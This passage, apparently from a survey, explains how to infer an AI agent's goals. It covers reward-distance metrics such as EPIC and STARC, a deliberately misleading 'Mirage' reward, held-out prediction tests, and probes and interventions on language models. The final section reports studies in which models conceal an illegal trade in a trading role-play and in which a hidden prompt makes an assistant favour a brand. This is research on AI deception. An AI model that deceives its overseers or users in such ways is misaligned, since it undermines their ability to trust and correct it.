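$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution, and convert it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

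Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. The first two terms in the brackets cancel this except for a constant, which the last term removes. The correlation does not depend on scale. Equivalent functions are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

The choice of transitions matters a great deal. In the example of the two rooms, L and R, the log-policy reward and the reward with the deposit have these standard forms if we weight rooms and actions equally:

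| Reward function | L, move | L, stay | R, stay | R, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy, door working or jammed | 1.10 | −1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| With deposit, door working | 1.10 | −1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| With deposit, door jammed from both sides | −7.90 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 7.90 |

On the transitions that occur with a working door, the distance is 0. On those that occur with a jammed door, it is 0.90.

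Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called "Mirage" to exploit this weakness. It equals the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. They compared Mirage with rewards learned in various ways, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward and measured their true return, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

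| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
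| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage would have looked almost perfect in a comparison on logged transitions, because a competent agent's log resembles the expert's moves. The imitating policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, although the rewards were badly wrong. Accurate imitation therefore doesn't show that the reward function learned with it is correct.

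EPIC limits how much anyone can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, but the limit grows with the size of the numbers in the true one. Those numbers can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with a better guarantee. Skalse and Abate's results on wrongly assumed planners use a distance of this kind. The steps are:

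1. Standardise each function for the actual dynamics $\tau$. One way is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, for example random movement, calculate its value $V^\pi$ under $R$, and set

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

2. Divide the result by its overall size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

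The average over successor states removes redistribution as well as shaping, so only differences in how the functions rank policies remain.

The guarantee concerns regret, the return lost by following the wrong reward function. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward $R_1$, and suppose that the inferred reward $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

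for some constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. Someone who switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ on the strength of $R_2$ therefore loses at most $U d$ of the whole range of possible returns. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for at least one pair of policies. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such lower bound.

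The guarantee covers only the dynamics used in the calculation, so a distance of 0 calculated with the door working is no guarantee once the door jams. The proofs also require a finite number of states. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, a reward equivalent to the true one should have had a distance of 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimates for a random reward and the opposite reward were 1.38 and 1.71, so the three rewards were ranked correctly despite the inaccurate values. In small random environments, where exact calculation was possible, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

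These distances also make disagreement among surrogates more informative. They obey the triangle inequality, so if two surrogates yield rewards 0.6 apart, at least one of the rewards is 0.3 or more from the agent's true reward, even when the true reward is unknown. Agreement gives no such bound, because two rewards that agree could both be any distance from the true one.

A reward function can be some way from the true one and still train a good policy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots. On ten manipulation tasks, the average EPIC distance between these functions and the reference reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. These distances were almost uncorrelated with how well the trained policies performed (rank correlation −0.08). This adds to the evidence from toxicity training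 that successful retraining doesn't identify the agent's own reward.

### Predicting the agent's choices

Measuring the distance between inferred and true rewards can validate a method, but not its verdict on an unfamiliar agent, whose true reward is unknown. If the observer can run the agent again, they can test the verdict by using it to predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

The observer should write down the prediction before the test, because a fixed habit with an extra rule can be made to fit any behaviour afterwards, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows. In CoinRun, for example, an observer might plan to test the agent on ten levels with the coin moved, and decide that three or more misses will count as evidence that it heads right rather than seeks the coin. If an agent that heads right misses the coin half the time and a coin-seeker misses it one time in ten,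 the probability of three or more misses is 0.95 for the first and 0.07 for the second.

The new environment has to be one where the rival explanations predict different choices and the verdict implies a particular choice. Bellot and colleagues provide a way to check the second condition. In their medical example, either treatment was consistent with everything known about the AI, so a correct forecast would have been luck and a wrong one wouldn't have refuted the supposed goal.

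The inferred goal should also predict the original agent's behaviour in the new environment better than a method that doesn't use goals, such as running the clone there and taking its choices as the prediction. If the clone does equally well, the goal has added nothing to the prediction.

Even a modest version of this test can be hard to pass. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simple form of IRL to estimate a value for each state in a small grid from the moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. These values predicted 45.2% of the held-out moves the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it made without reasoning. Guessing among the four moves would give 25%. The method predicted an optimal planner's moves substantially better, so its limitations don't fully explain the low figures.

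A failed prediction shows that the account of the agent is wrong somewhere, but doesn't show which part is wrong. The agent may have a different goal from the one inferred, a mistaken belief about its surroundings, or a habit of not acting on what it knows. Researchers need to examine the agent's internal workings to distinguish these possibilities.

### Looking inside and intervening

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes of the original model, GPT-OSS-20B. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

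The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time.

A useless key could distract the agent even in a grid with no door. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% in matching grids without a key. "Reach the goal" summarises this agent's behaviour well, but it leaves out an attraction to keys that was not part of the prompt.

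In the map that the probes recovered, about 75% of squares were correct before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to have made the model represent the whole grid less accurately and its next move more accurately.

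A surrogate fitted to the agent's moves could not have shown this, because its map would not be the agent's. If it went straight from grid to move, it would also have no reasoning to compare before and after. And it would not have revealed the agent's pull towards keys if the moves were logged on grids without keys.

The probes still don't show that the model used the map, since Arghal and colleagues changed its choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Okcu and colleagues also gained little control by editing activations, but when they inserted part of the written reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the inserted text. They also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall despite correctly reporting that the way was blocked, so an observer would have been wrong to explain those moves by a false belief.

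Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) transplanted something closer to a goal between runs of a code-generating model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, they gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and found 122 attention heads whose outputs encoded the next subtask before the model began to write it. When they copied these outputs into a run in another programming language, the model carried out at least part of the same subtask about 87% of the time, in different code. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the representation changed what the original model did.

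The results of disabling a component can be harder to interpret. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads from reading the task, the model did nearly as well as before, apparently because other heads took over. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250. If they had stopped at 122, they might have concluded that those heads didn't matter.

### Whose objective it is

The prompt supplied the subtasks in that experiment, so the intervention shows how the model carried out a goal it had been given. It does not show whether the model has any goals without such a prompt. Shkolnikov (2026) sets out a causal framework for this problem in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the plan to deceive came from the script. Likewise, a language model told to play a trader who must protect a profit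 may conceal an illegal trade because the role calls for it.

The framework separates four claims that a deceptive answer might seem to support:

- The model had already made the choice that it later reports.
- It preferred the false answer, and random sampling didn't just happen to pick it.
- It preferred that answer because it would mislead someone.
- The objective behind the deception originated in the model.

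Shkolnikov asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so the models could not yet have chosen a particular number, but they still named one when asked later.

In a version of the trading scenario, the models responded to the chance of misleading someone. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher, and Qwen's 13 points higher, when the manager didn't already know about the inside tip, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. This supports the third claim but not the fourth. Spelling out the tactic added another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, far more than supplying an objective and a motive for concealment did, so much of the deception came from the instructions.

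A surrogate can mislead an observer if the log it was trained on leaves out the original agent's instructions. For example, a company might use a hidden prompt to tell its assistant to favour one brand. A clone trained only on the visible conversations would learn that preference in its weights. A detector could correctly show that the clone favours the brand regardless of its instructions, even though the original would stop as soon as the company changed the prompt. The observer can test for this directly by running the original with the instruction removed or reversed.

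If the behaviour persists, the instruction wasn't its only cause, but the objective may still have come from training data. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment has shown that a deceptive objective originated in the model rather than outside it. That standard is hard to meet, since everything a trained model does depends on its training. For someone deciding whether to deploy the agent, where an objective came from matters less than whether it persists when the instructions change, which can be tested on the original agent.
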